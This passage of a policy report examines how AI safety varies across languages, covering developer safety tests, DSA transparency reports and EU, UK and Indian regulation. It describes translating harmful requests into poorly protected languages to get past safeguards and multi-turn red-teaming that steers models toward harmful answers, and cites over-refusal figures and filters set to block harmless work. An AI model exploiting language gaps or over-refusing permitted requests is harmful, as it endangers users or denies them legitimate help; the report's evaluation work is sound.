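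Among larger and newer open models, the safety gap between English and other languages varies by model. There is convincing evidence of a gap for Olmo, which did worse outside English on two sets of prompts, but the gap is very small for Qwen3.5. A model is therefore not necessarily less safe in every other language than in English.

Differences of a few points are much less reliable, especially when only one automated judge labelled the answers. In the institutes' test, the judge disagreed with people often enough to create or hide such a gap in Japanese or Telugu. The 12.8% agreement in *IndicSafe* is also poor evidence of how many users receive unsafe answers.

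Poor translation is probably a smaller problem than poor judging. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how language affected safety. That result covers two sets of prompts translated from English. Even a perfect translation can miss a local insult or refer to a law that does not apply.

Independent evidence on closed models is limited. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test used only 14 prompts per language, so the gap between English and Yoruba could be due to chance, but the gap between English and Igala probably isn't. *HealMed* tested newer closed models, but only for refusals of medical questions. None of these studies measured how often the leading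 closed models of late 2026 give harmful answers in different languages.

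## What AI developers publish about languages

Developers of closed models run their own safety tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, names the languages in which it tests for harmful answers but publishes one average for all of them. OpenAI also publishes yearly DSA reports on ChatGPT and some of its other services.

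| Model or software | Languages supported | Languages in safety tests | Results by language | Native speakers | Filters and monitoring by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Described as multilingual | 7 | Not published | Not mentioned | Tests ran without them |
| OpenAI's moderation software, September 2024 | Not published | At least 40, ten of them named | Only comparisons with an older version | Not mentioned | No error rates |
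| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, open-weight models | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

"Not published" means the developer's account of its tests lacks the information, though the developer may still have done the work. A developer marked "not examined" may or may not have published the information, so the table supports no conclusion about Google or open-weight models, which anyone can download.

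In the card for its previous Claude model, Anthropic mentions that Claude's output quality varies by language. This appears in the summary of how Anthropic trained the model. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful changes to that summary in the card for the newest model, which came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

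### Anthropic's tests in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the company sent the model single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The requests covered 16 subjects, such as illegal drugs and violent extremism, and included both harmful requests and harmless ones on sensitive topics. Of these languages, only English and French are official EU languages, so the test did not cover the other 22.

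Anthropic first ran each test without added instructions through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. It then ran each test on its own chat service, Claude.ai, where the model is given a set of standing instructions called a system prompt. The violation rates below are 100% minus the share of harmless responses that Anthropic reports.

| | Violation rate, API | Violation rate, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
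|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The Claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's violation rate to less than a tenth of its API level. An Estonian company that builds a product on Claude has to write its own system prompt, so the Claude.ai figure may not apply to its users.

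Anthropic graded strictly, so not every violation was dangerous. Answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail counted as violations. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for an injection, then explained how to make the injection safer.

### What the average can hide

Claude's violation rate on Claude.ai averaged 0.47% across the seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate in any one of them, such as Hindi, could not have exceeded 3.3% (seven times 0.47%), even if Claude had made no mistakes in the other six. This is reassuring for those seven languages.

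The API average rules out much less. By the same calculation, the rate in Hindi could have been as high as 37%. Less extreme rates, such as 4% in each of the other six languages and 13% in Hindi, would also average about 5.3%.

Averages have hidden similar weaknesses before. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall violation rate of about 2%, but the model failed more than a quarter of the time on illegal drugs. Readers could see this because Anthropic also reported results by subject.

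The same summary mentions "minimal differences" between the seven languages, so Anthropic apparently compared them in that card. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives only the average. It attributes most of the decline from Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The average doesn't show whether the decline was similar in all seven languages or much larger in one.

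Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, has a similar explanation in its summary. The new model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances.

Anthropic seems to have enough data to publish results by language. Splitting a sample into seven equal parts multiplies the margin of error for each part by about 2.6, the square root of seven. For Fable 5.1, the margin would grow from 0.08 to about 0.2 percentage points on Claude.ai, and from 0.73 to about 2 points on the API. Both margins would be small enough to reveal a violation rate of 13% in Hindi.

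Such figures would also depend on how well the grading works in each language. In the joint test by national institutes, the automated judge disagreed with people on up to 18.9% of answers, depending on the language. If Anthropic's grading wrongly passed one in every 100 Korean answers, the reported violation rate for Korean would be one percentage point too low, an error twice the size of the average rate on Claude.ai. Anthropic had policy experts review transcripts, but its account of the tests omits which languages they read and how often the grading agreed with native speakers.

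### Longer conversations

Claude does much worse when a user leads it towards a harmful answer over several messages. To test this, Anthropic's experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The table shows how often Fable 5.1 responded safely on two subjects.

| | Single requests, API | Conversations, API | Single requests, Claude.ai | Conversations, Claude.ai |
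|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

Anthropic reports single-request results for all the tested languages but does not state which languages it used in the longer conversations, where the model is weakest. Those conversations also tend to require more judgment than refusing a request does. For example, a model has to recognise an indirect or idiomatic hint at suicide before it can offer help.

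One new test covers covert political influence. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and in some of them the simulated user asks for help adapting a government's propaganda for new audiences. Real campaigns would often do this by translating it, so the test's languages matter too.

Publishing the results of these tests by language would require more data. The API figure for suicide and self-harm already has a margin of error of 14 points, which would grow to about 37 if Anthropic divided the same conversations among seven languages. Software can easily generate more conversations, but people who know each language would still need to check that the simulated user sounds natural and that the grading is right.

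### Ability in 42 languages

Anthropic tests what Claude knows in many more languages than it tests for safety. Its card gives results for two sets of exam-style questions:

- **Global MMLU** covers 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Fable 5.1 answered 94.0% correctly on average.
- **MILU** covers ten Indian languages and English, and includes questions about local culture. Fable 5.1 answered 93.0% correctly.

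Of the ten Indian languages, only Hindi also appears in the safety test. A Tamil speaker can therefore learn that Claude does well on a set of questions that includes Tamil, but not how often it gives harmful answers in Tamil.

These averages can also hide a weak language. If Claude scored 95.5% in 41 languages and 32.5% in a 42nd, the average would still be 94.0%. The published average does not rule out such a gap, though it is unlikely in a model this capable.

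A high score on exam questions is not evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests. Greater ability in a language can increase the risk, since the four small models described earlier gave fewer harmful answers in languages they understood poorly. A model that can answer exam questions in Igbo no longer has that accidental protection, so it needs safeguards that work in Igbo.

### Filters and monitoring

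Anthropic ran these safety tests without the additional safeguards in its public products, such as real-time monitoring of conversations. This makes sense for judging the model itself, but users interact with the model and the safeguards together. The safeguards may stop many of the harmful answers counted above. They may also block harmless requests, which the 0% over-refusal rate does not count.

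Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless or borderline requests because it wanted a wider safety margin while it improved the filters. If a filter blocks more of these requests in Polish than in English, programmers who write in Polish will find Claude less useful. An over-refusal test that leaves out the filter would not show this difference.

Outside companies also tested the cybersecurity safeguards. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic's description of this work does not mention the languages of the prompts, so readers cannot tell whether any of the testing helped protect Estonian speakers.

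OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the methods the company uses to monitor its products: classifiers, models that reason about content, blocklists, user reports, human review and matching against known files. Language affects some of these methods more than others. Matching a known image doesn't depend on language, but a blocklist of words has to be written for each language, and a user's report helps only if a person or system can understand it.

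### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real conversations and from people who tried to make the model misbehave. It found that the model responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests.

Requests from real conversations avoid translation problems because people wrote them in their own words, but a sample that reflects real use contains few requests in small languages. If one request in 1,000 were in Estonian, a model could fail every Estonian request and its overall violation rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Developers would have to collect extra Estonian requests to get a useful result for that language.

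In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning was about tests for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally to a language that a test left out.

### OpenAI's DSA reports

OpenAI's DSA reports consist of spreadsheets with the official figures and a written explanation. The first report covers 17 February to 31 December 2024, and the second 2025. Both include ChatGPT, its web search, a developer forum and GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise and share. The second also includes the video generator Sora.

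The reports mainly concern what users upload, share or search for. In the 2024 report, OpenAI lists the actions it can take, such as closing an account, disabling a link to a shared conversation, blocking a reported search result, or removing a GPT from its store. Counts of these actions don't measure how often ChatGPT gives a harmful answer, so even a complete breakdown by language would not provide a violation rate for Estonian.

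#### Staff

OpenAI says people usually review individual violations that can lead to closing an account. These reviewers receive training in OpenAI's rules, and internal experts regularly check their work. Other staff look for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud, and human raters check samples of automated decisions.

The written report does not give the number of reviewers or the languages they read. Their languages also matter for the quality checks, because a rater who cannot read Lithuanian is unlikely to notice when a classifier misjudges a Lithuanian post.

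#### Accuracy

The 2024 report includes some information on accuracy by language. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a new version of its moderation software, which checks text and images for harassment, self-harm, violence and other harms. On an internal test, the new version scored 42% higher than the old one, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric is closely related to the average precision that Tonneau and colleagues used for Twitter.

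The software improved in 98% of the languages tested. OpenAI's report does not include the number of languages, but there must have been at least 40, because 39 out of 40 rounds to 98% and no result with fewer languages does.

Readers cannot tell how well the software works now from the size of an improvement alone. In the Twitter study, the best classifier scored only 0.02 in Turkish, and a 42% improvement would raise that to about 0.028. OpenAI says its old software had limited support for languages other than English, so some languages may have started from a similarly low level.

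OpenAI also names ten languages in which the new version did better than the old one did in English: Chinese, English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. This is more useful because it sets a common minimum. But OpenAI does not give the old English score, and the new version might still be much better in English than in Polish. The list leaves out 17 of the EU's 24 official languages, including Estonian.

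The written section on accuracy contains no error rate for any language. The DSA did not require one, since only very large platforms must break down their accuracy figures by language.

#### The 2025 report

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* is less specific. It states that people supplement the automated systems but doesn't describe those people's languages or the software's performance. For the figures, it refers readers to spreadsheets based on the European Commission's harmonised template.

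The template allows for more disclosure. The files listed in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) include one on automated moderation and one on human resources. OpenAI follows the template's rule on blanks and zeros, and it had no duty to report ChatGPT's moderators by language in 2025, so a blank in those rows would not mean that OpenAI had no one who read Estonian.

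Some of OpenAI's counting methods could mislead readers who compare its figures with a platform's. OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of the service. For broad categories of harm, it also calculates response times as the median of the medians for narrower categories, without weighting them by number of notices. If it handled 998 notices of one type in one hour each and two of another type in 99 hours each, the reported median would be 50 hours, although nearly every notice took one hour.

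ChatGPT's search, which has 159.1 million EU users, will face stricter DSA duties from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI will therefore probably have to explain more in future reports.

OpenAI publishes some figures twice a year, which shows that it can regularly count and disclose its enforcement work. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. This total is a count of reports sent, and it combines all languages and types of material.

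### Comparison with platforms

Of the three kinds of information that Article 42(2) requires from platforms, the developers' documents have a partial counterpart to only one.

| Platforms must publish | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card | Written parts of OpenAI's DSA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moderators for each language | Not published | Not published |
| Staff qualifications and language skills | Mentions crowd workers and policy experts, without their languages | Mentions trained reviewers, without their languages |
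| Accuracy in each language | Average violation and over-refusal rates for seven languages | Improvements over older software, with ten languages named |

The missing staff numbers matter less, since nobody reviews each of a chatbot's answers, but people still shape a model's safeguards. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside companies to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. If none of them reads Estonian, Estonian speakers depend entirely on what the model has learned in other languages. A developer could publish the number of these workers by language as easily as Meta reports that it has three Estonian reviewers.

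Facebook and Instagram publish accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, but outsiders do not know exactly how they chose the posts they tested. Anthropic's test covers only seven languages, but the company reports violation and over-refusal rates side by side, with margins of error, and runs the updated test on older models so that readers can compare models. A table with both rates for all 24 languages would be more informative than anything either company publishes now.

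It would still describe test prompts rather than real conversations. Most Claude users never ask for harmful content, so a violation rate of 0.47% does not mean that one in 200 users receives it.

### Reasons for limited disclosure

In discussing its results for Fable 5.1, Anthropic does not explain why it combined the languages. It warns against comparing scores for long conversations on different subjects, since it grades each subject by its own criteria. That reason would not rule out comparing scores for the same subject in Arabic and Korean.

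OpenAI attributes some gaps in its 2024 report to having nothing to count, for example because no EU government had sent it an order. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI adds that differences between services, users and legal duties can make figures hard to compare. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains the lack of error rates by language.

Security would be a stronger reason for withholding results by language, although neither company gives it in these documents. If a published table showed that a model's safeguards were weakest in Latvian, criminals could translate their requests into Latvian. But they could also find this out without the table by sending a few dozen prompts in several languages, as researchers have done since 2023. A developer could also give the results to a regulator first and publish them once it had fixed the worst gaps.

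## What regulators can already demand from AI developers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the equivalent of a VLOP for search. OpenAI had reported that an average of 159.1 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function each month, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. ChatGPT must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer monthly average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

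OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, pay for yearly audits and give researchers access to data. It will not have to count its Estonian-speaking reviewers as Meta does, because that rule doesn't apply to search engines. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, gives regulators further powers, which also cover the models behind Claude and Gemini. Neither law makes developers publish a violation rate for each language, but regulators can use both to ask for one.

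### Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that a service counts as a search engine under the DSA only if it lets people search more or less the whole web. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web.

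People also use ChatGPT without searching, for example to draft a letter or talk about a personal problem. Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the designation covers those conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. That precedent could leave ordinary chat outside the designation.

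But Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that the chat function could be covered as a "related system". Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from both its service and its related systems, and PPC Land reports that the Commission can investigate those systems too.

The broad reading has a practical advantage because it applies the same duties whether or not ChatGPT searches the web. When ChatGPT does search, a language model still writes the answer from the results, so a safeguard that fails in Estonian chat can also fail in an Estonian search answer. Someone who asks about a drug overdose may not notice whether ChatGPT searched first. The DSA's extra duties clearly apply to a search answer, but OpenAI could argue that they don't apply to an answer written without a search, even though the user faces the same danger. The Commission or the EU's courts will have to settle which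 reading is right.

### Why OpenAI can leave out the language figures

In Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, the rules on half-yearly reports, user numbers and the publication of risk assessments name both platforms and search engines. Paragraph 2, which covers moderators and accuracy by language, names only platforms.

The harmonised template makes the same division. Its first column lists which companies must complete each row, and the European Commission marked the language rows "Only for VLOPs".

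| Part of the template | Platforms | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of moderators, in total and by language | Required | Not required |
| Moderators' qualifications, training and support | Required | Not required |
| Automated measures and their accuracy, by language | Required | Not required |
| Automated measures and their accuracy, overall | Required | Required |
| Description of automated tools and safeguards | Required | Required |
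| Users in each member state | Required | Required |

The DSA and its reporting template, which are both binding, do not require search engines to report their moderation teams' qualifications and linguistic expertise. OpenAI can therefore lawfully leave those rows of the template blank in its first report as a VLOSE, due around the end of February 2027. The European Commission's summary of the DSA's transparency rules says that search engines as well as platforms must report this information, but the same page states that it is not an interpretation of the law.

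It could still use other parts of the template. Every provider has to describe its accuracy indicators in a free-text field, and the instructions suggest explaining, where possible, how accuracy varies between groups. They give demographic categories and types of products as examples, but a company could add languages.

#### Answers that no user wrote

Extending Article 42(2) to search engines would not by itself produce a violation rate for Estonian, because the DSA defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system.

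Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for January to June 2026 relies on this distinction. A footnote states that Bing's search and generative AI features generally do not perform "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users do not provide the output. OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT, even if the Commission had called it a platform. The language figures would then cover how well OpenAI checks shared conversations and uploaded files, but not what the model writes.

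The argument is weaker for prompts, because users provide them. Microsoft suspends people who break the rules of Bing's image and video generators, which looks much like moderation on a platform. It received 1,817 appeals about such decisions in the half-year.

Labeling ChatGPT a platform would have had another drawback, according to Stan, because the label carried protection from liability. Under the DSA, a company that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for illegal ones until it knows about them. Regulators who wanted language figures for ChatGPT would have had to weigh them against the risk that OpenAI would claim this protection for its model's answers.

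#### Bing and Google Search

Bing, a search engine with AI features, has no duty to break its figures down by language. The web version of its report describes how Microsoft trains its reviewers but omits their number and languages. It also lists Bing's average monthly users in each member state, from 34.5 million in Germany to 0.5 million in Estonia and 0.3 million in Malta.

Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, "under blocking and over blocking" for the classifiers that check searches and prompts, but it publishes no values for any language on the page where it says this. Without requiring a new measure, a regulator could ask whether the company already calculates these rates by language and request the results. The results might explain why Copilot's moderation acted on so few Dutch election questions in the 2025 study.

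Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers both its search engine and its platforms, which makes the gap easy to see. A table gives the number of reviewers in each official language for Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. For Estonian, YouTube had 38 and the other three had none. The table has no column for Search, although Google listed 4.7 million complaints about Search in those six months, excluding complaints about adverts, almost ten times as many as for YouTube.

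### Risk assessments

Regardless of what the template omits, OpenAI must first "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of its service, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. These include illegal content and harm to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) confirms that this duty, in Article 34, and the duty to reduce the risks, in Article 35, apply to search engines as well as platforms.

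Article 34 also requires the assessment to take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state. This is the DSA's clearest basis for asking about ChatGPT's risks in a particular language. If OpenAI assessed the risk of harmful answers about suicide but tested only English prompts, it would have no direct evidence about the risk to someone who asks in Estonian, and the Commission could reasonably call the assessment incomplete.

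The clause is short, however, and doesn't require a minimum number of languages, a testing method or published results for each language. OpenAI might try to satisfy it with a general paragraph about translation quality. The Commission would then have to show that this was not a diligent assessment. It could point to models such as Olmo, which did much worse in translation than in English.

A company has to repeat the risk assessment every year and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A new model could count as such a function. If so, OpenAI would have to consider the model's safety in different languages before release, when it could still retrain the model or delay it in some countries. OpenAI may dispute that a new model counts, because the DSA was not written with model releases in mind.

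In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to adequately assess the risks of illegal products, PPC Land reports. The fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation. In January 2026 the Commission also opened a DSA investigation into Grok, the chatbot inside X, though neither case concerned languages.

#### Reducing the risks

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company finds, such as testing and adapting algorithms or changing the resources for moderation. If ChatGPT's safeguards were weak in Latvian, OpenAI could train the model on Latvian examples, improve its filters or hire people to check them. The law lets the company choose the measure, but a regulator can still ask whether it worked. Answering that requires results for Latvian from before and after the change.

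The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that large platforms and search engines have moderators who know the local language and context. A company can choose other measures if it can show that they are effective.

On its DSA page, OpenAI asks people to write in English and says it will use translation tools for other languages and reply in English. It is unclear from the page whether this covers users' reports of illegal content or only requests from authorities. If it covers users, OpenAI should consider in its risk assessment how many Estonians or Latvians this discourages from reporting. Facebook received few reports from Myanmar partly because its reporting form was in English.

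#### What the public sees, and when

The Commission receives a risk assessment soon after the company completes it, but the public may wait much longer. Article 42 requires a company to publish the assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. OpenAI's first audit will cover a period that starts when the duties apply, so its first assessment might not be public until early 2028. Companies can publish before the deadline, as Google chose to do with its *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), which covers Google Search as well as the company's platforms.

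Prighter's copy of Article 42 also allows a company to remove information from the public versions of its assessment and audit if publishing it could expose significant security weaknesses in the service. The company must still send the complete reports to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the removal. It therefore can't use the risk of helping criminals as a reason to withhold results by language from regulators.

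### Audits and access to data

The yearly audits under Article 37 also cover search engines. Google's auditor, EY, wrote a separate report for each of Google's five designated services, including Search, and completed them on 27 August 2025. OpenAI's auditor will have to judge whether OpenAI met its duties under Articles 34 and 35. The auditor could therefore ask which languages OpenAI tested and repeat some of the tests with people who speak them.

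The auditor, which OpenAI chooses, does not have to do this for all 24 languages. It chooses methods that let it reach a conclusion about the duty as a whole. It is most likely to examine Estonian closely if OpenAI makes specific, checkable claims about Estonian in its own assessment.

Article 40 lets the Commission and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, request the data they need to check compliance without waiting for the audit. They can also require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. For example, they could ask OpenAI for the number of test prompts in each official language, the violation and over-refusal rates, and the share of answers that native speakers checked. OpenAI would have to disclose if it had run no tests in a particular language, such as Maltese.

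#### Researchers

Researchers can also apply for internal data, but a national regulator must first approve them. According to the European Commission, they must belong to a research institution and make their results available to the public for free. Their project must help to identify systemic risks in the EU or assess a company's efforts to reduce them. A comparison of ChatGPT's safety in 24 languages would fit that purpose well.

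The most useful data would be data that outsiders cannot produce by sending prompts. A university can measure how often ChatGPT answers harmful requests in Estonian, but it cannot see how many real conversations are in Estonian, how often filters block them or what share of users' reports leads to action. This data would need protection, because people tell chatbots about their health and families. Reporting only totals for each language would avoid most of the privacy risk.

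Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect this to cover what is public on ChatGPT's interface. ChatGPT conversations are private unless a user shares them, so much less is public there than on X, where anyone can read most posts.

The procedure has produced little so far. Germany's regulator had received eight applications for internal data by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, PPC Land reports. But AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. This is a relevant precedent for a study of ChatGPT's languages, which would also examine an AI feature of a search engine.

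Regulators may also get information from employees. The Commission runs a tool that lets staff anonymously report harmful practices at designated platforms and search engines. The public learned about Facebook's missing reviewers and classifiers in Myanmar and Ethiopia largely from people inside the company. An OpenAI employee who knew that nobody had tested the filters in Lithuanian could now report this directly to the Commission.

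### The AI Act

The DSA applies to OpenAI through one product. Anthropic has no service designated under it, and an Estonian company's customer service bot may use Claude without a search function. The AI Act covers the general-purpose models themselves if the developer offers them in the EU, wherever it is based.

#### Documentation

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for each model and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its design and training, and the origin and main characteristics of its data. Developers of the most capable models must also include their evaluation methods and results, and describe any red teaming.

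The annex has no entry for languages. A developer could describe a safety test in full but report only one average across seven languages, as Anthropic does in its system card. The AI Office would at least see the method and could ask for the results for each language.

Developers must also give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Weak safeguards in Estonian are arguably one such limitation. An Estonian firm deciding whether to add its own filter would find this information more useful than a published average.

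Developers must also produce a third document, a public summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template for it includes a description of the languages in the data. The summary can show that a model was trained on very little Maltese, but not how the model responds to a dangerous request in Maltese.

#### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and this group likely includes all the leading closed models. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, try to break the models' safeguards, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

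An English-only evaluation would clearly be incomplete, because anyone can translate a request. For dangers such as chemical weapons, the AI Office has a strong case for demanding tests in several languages, including some that are not official EU languages.

The case is weaker for everyday harms. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and to large-scale effects. Poor advice to Estonians with eating disorders may not qualify as a systemic risk, even if such advice is much more common in Estonian than in English. The DSA's duty to consider users' well-being fits this harm better, but it applies only to designated services.

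#### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance, and the rest must do so in another way.

The Code's model documentation form lists language as one of the characteristics of training data that a developer can describe. Its safety chapter sets stricter requirements for how developers assess risks. It names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, and requires developers to look for other systemic risks. But it does not require a separate safety result for each EU language, so a signatory could follow it without testing in Estonian unless its own analysis showed that the language mattered to one of these risks.

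That seems most likely with manipulation. A model that refused to write election propaganda in English but wrote it convincingly in Slovak could affect a whole country, even though Slovak speakers are only about 1% of the EU's population.

#### Requests and independent tests

The AI Office has two powers it could use to obtain figures on how developers meet these general duties. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

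Regulators can obtain existing test results by requesting them from the developer. If the developer never ran the test, the AI Office may be able to run one itself. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model when the information it has received is not enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

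The AI Office could verify a developer's violation rate in Estonian by sending the model a few hundred new prompts and having Estonian speakers judge the answers. The developer could not prepare for those prompts. This would be a stronger check than comparing a platform's moderator counts with its personnel records. The developer could give the office access to the version with its filters on, so that the results would reflect what users receive.

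Article 92 lets the AI Office use this power only if it has unresolved doubts about compliance or suspects a systemic risk. To run tests in 24 languages, it would also need people who can write and judge prompts in each one. The joint test by national institutes showed how unreliable an automated judge can be without them.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties applied, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

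The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu after opening proceedings. With that as a rough guide, an AI Act case opened on the first possible day would end in March 2028. Developers would probably have released several generations of models by then, so an early request for information may help Estonian speakers more than a late fine.

### The UK and India

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom issues codes on how services should deal with illegal content. The codes recommend that large or higher-risk services consider their UK users' language needs, as identified in their risk assessments, when they decide on resources for moderation. These languages could include Polish, but also Urdu or Arabic, which have no row in the EU's template.

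The recommendation does not specify how many moderators a company needs or require it to publish how many it has. It is not binding. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the related legal duties, but it may use another method that works as well. The duties are binding, and companies that breach them can be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher.

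Ofcom said in November 2024 that AI tools count as search services under the Act if they search several websites or databases. A chatbot that answers only from its model raised the same difficulty as in the EU, because it doesn't search the web or let users share content with each other. But Ofcom could ask OpenAI how it had considered the languages of its British users for ChatGPT's search function.

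India has relied on promises from companies. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers committed to stronger testing of their models across languages and cultures, especially for the Global South. Such testing is closer to what Tamil or Kiswahili speakers need than a count of staff, and the commitment covers it explicitly, which the AI Act does not. But the commitment is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it or use it to obtain the test results.

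## How a regulator could require and check coverage by language

India's voluntary commitments and the EU's laws don't specify exactly what a developer should report about languages such as Tamil or Estonian. Without a common form, each company can choose its own languages, prompts and measures, as platforms did before the harmonised template. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that the New Delhi commitments could become "a mere box-checking exercise" unless more organisations and money support the testing. Researchers have already proposed parts of a stricter system.

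### Proposals for platforms

Platforms report how many moderators read each language, but not whether that is enough. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* recommends that they also publish the volume of content in each language, the workload their moderators can handle, and how common harmful content is. It also recommends extending these duties beyond the EU.

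X's English-language staffing shows why all three matter. X had about 27 moderators per million daily posts in English. That number "tells us little about whether this level of staffing is sufficient", according to the study, as quoted by The Media Leader. If each moderator reviewed 700 posts a day, together they could check 18,900 posts per million, or 1.9%. In the Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, moderators would have had to check the 3.2% of posts with the highest scores to see about half of the hateful ones. At 700 posts a day each and with similar software, X's staff could not have checked enough posts to reach that level.

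Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, suggest ways to compare each language with English. Mukherjee works on user safety at the freelance marketplace Upwork, and Mathew on policy at the dating app Bumble. One of their measures uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

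A language's "F1 parity" is its F1 score divided by the English score, so 1 means the two scores are equal. Equal scores can still hide unequal treatment, as these invented figures show. They assume 10,000 posts in each language, 100 of which break a rule.

| | English | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 40 | 10 |
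| Harmless posts flagged | about 7 | 60 |

F1 parity is 1, yet the software flags nine times as many harmless posts in Estonian. BSR found a similar imbalance between Arabic and Hebrew at Meta. Mukherjee and Mathew also propose a stricter measure, equalised odds. It separately compares recall and the share of harmless posts flagged, then takes the worse of the two ratios, which would be about 0.11 in the Estonian example.

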